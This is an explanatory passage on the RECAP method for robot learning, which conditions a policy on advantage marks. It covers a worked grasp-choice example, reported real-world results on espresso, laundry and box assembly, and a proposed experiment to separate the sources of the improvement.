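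For instance, if ten steps reduce the predicted number of remaining steps from 200 to 180, the robot made more progress than expected and the advantage is positive. When the robot is in use, the policy receives the "better" mark as an input at every step and produces the kind of action that was given that mark.

Suppose the robot grasps a box by the edge in 70% of the data and by the corner in 30%. A fifth of the edge grasps and four fifths of the corner grasps are marked "better". Corner grasps then make up 24 of every 38 marked examples, so the policy chooses the corner 63% of the time. A setting called β can strengthen this preference. At β = 2, the policy would choose the corner 87% of the time.

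Unlike ordinary cloning, this approach also trains on failed runs. The policy learns what bad actions look like without learning to prefer them. Lauffer and colleagues had to exclude the student's own turns from the training targets so that it wouldn't learn its own mistakes, and the marks are another way to deal with that problem.

RECAP also avoids the late-scorer problem in Rohatgi and colleagues' example. Its value model takes only the current image and instruction as input, but RECAP calculates an action's advantage from what happened several steps later. If the value model detects a drop only after the cup has fallen, RECAP can still mark the action that caused it, although the policy benefits only in later runs.

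On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These results are strong evidence that the combination works outside a laboratory.

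These results are weaker evidence about compounding error. The robot made many separate drinks during the 13-hour session, so the session doesn't show how it would perform on a single very long task. The failure rate could have halved because the robot made fewer first mistakes, recovered better, or both. Amin and colleagues say the method lets the policy learn to correct the mistakes it actually makes, but the main results combine the effects of human corrections, the robot's own attempts and the value model.

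One set of robot runs could help separate these effects. Researchers could use the runs to train a scorer that rates actions, as Attarian and Park and their colleagues did, and use it to rerank the unchanged policy's actions. They could then retrain two copies of the policy on the same runs, one with the human corrections and one without. To test recovery, they would start all three versions just after a typical mistake, such as a dropped cup or a half-folded shirt that has slipped off the table, and count how often each finishes the task.
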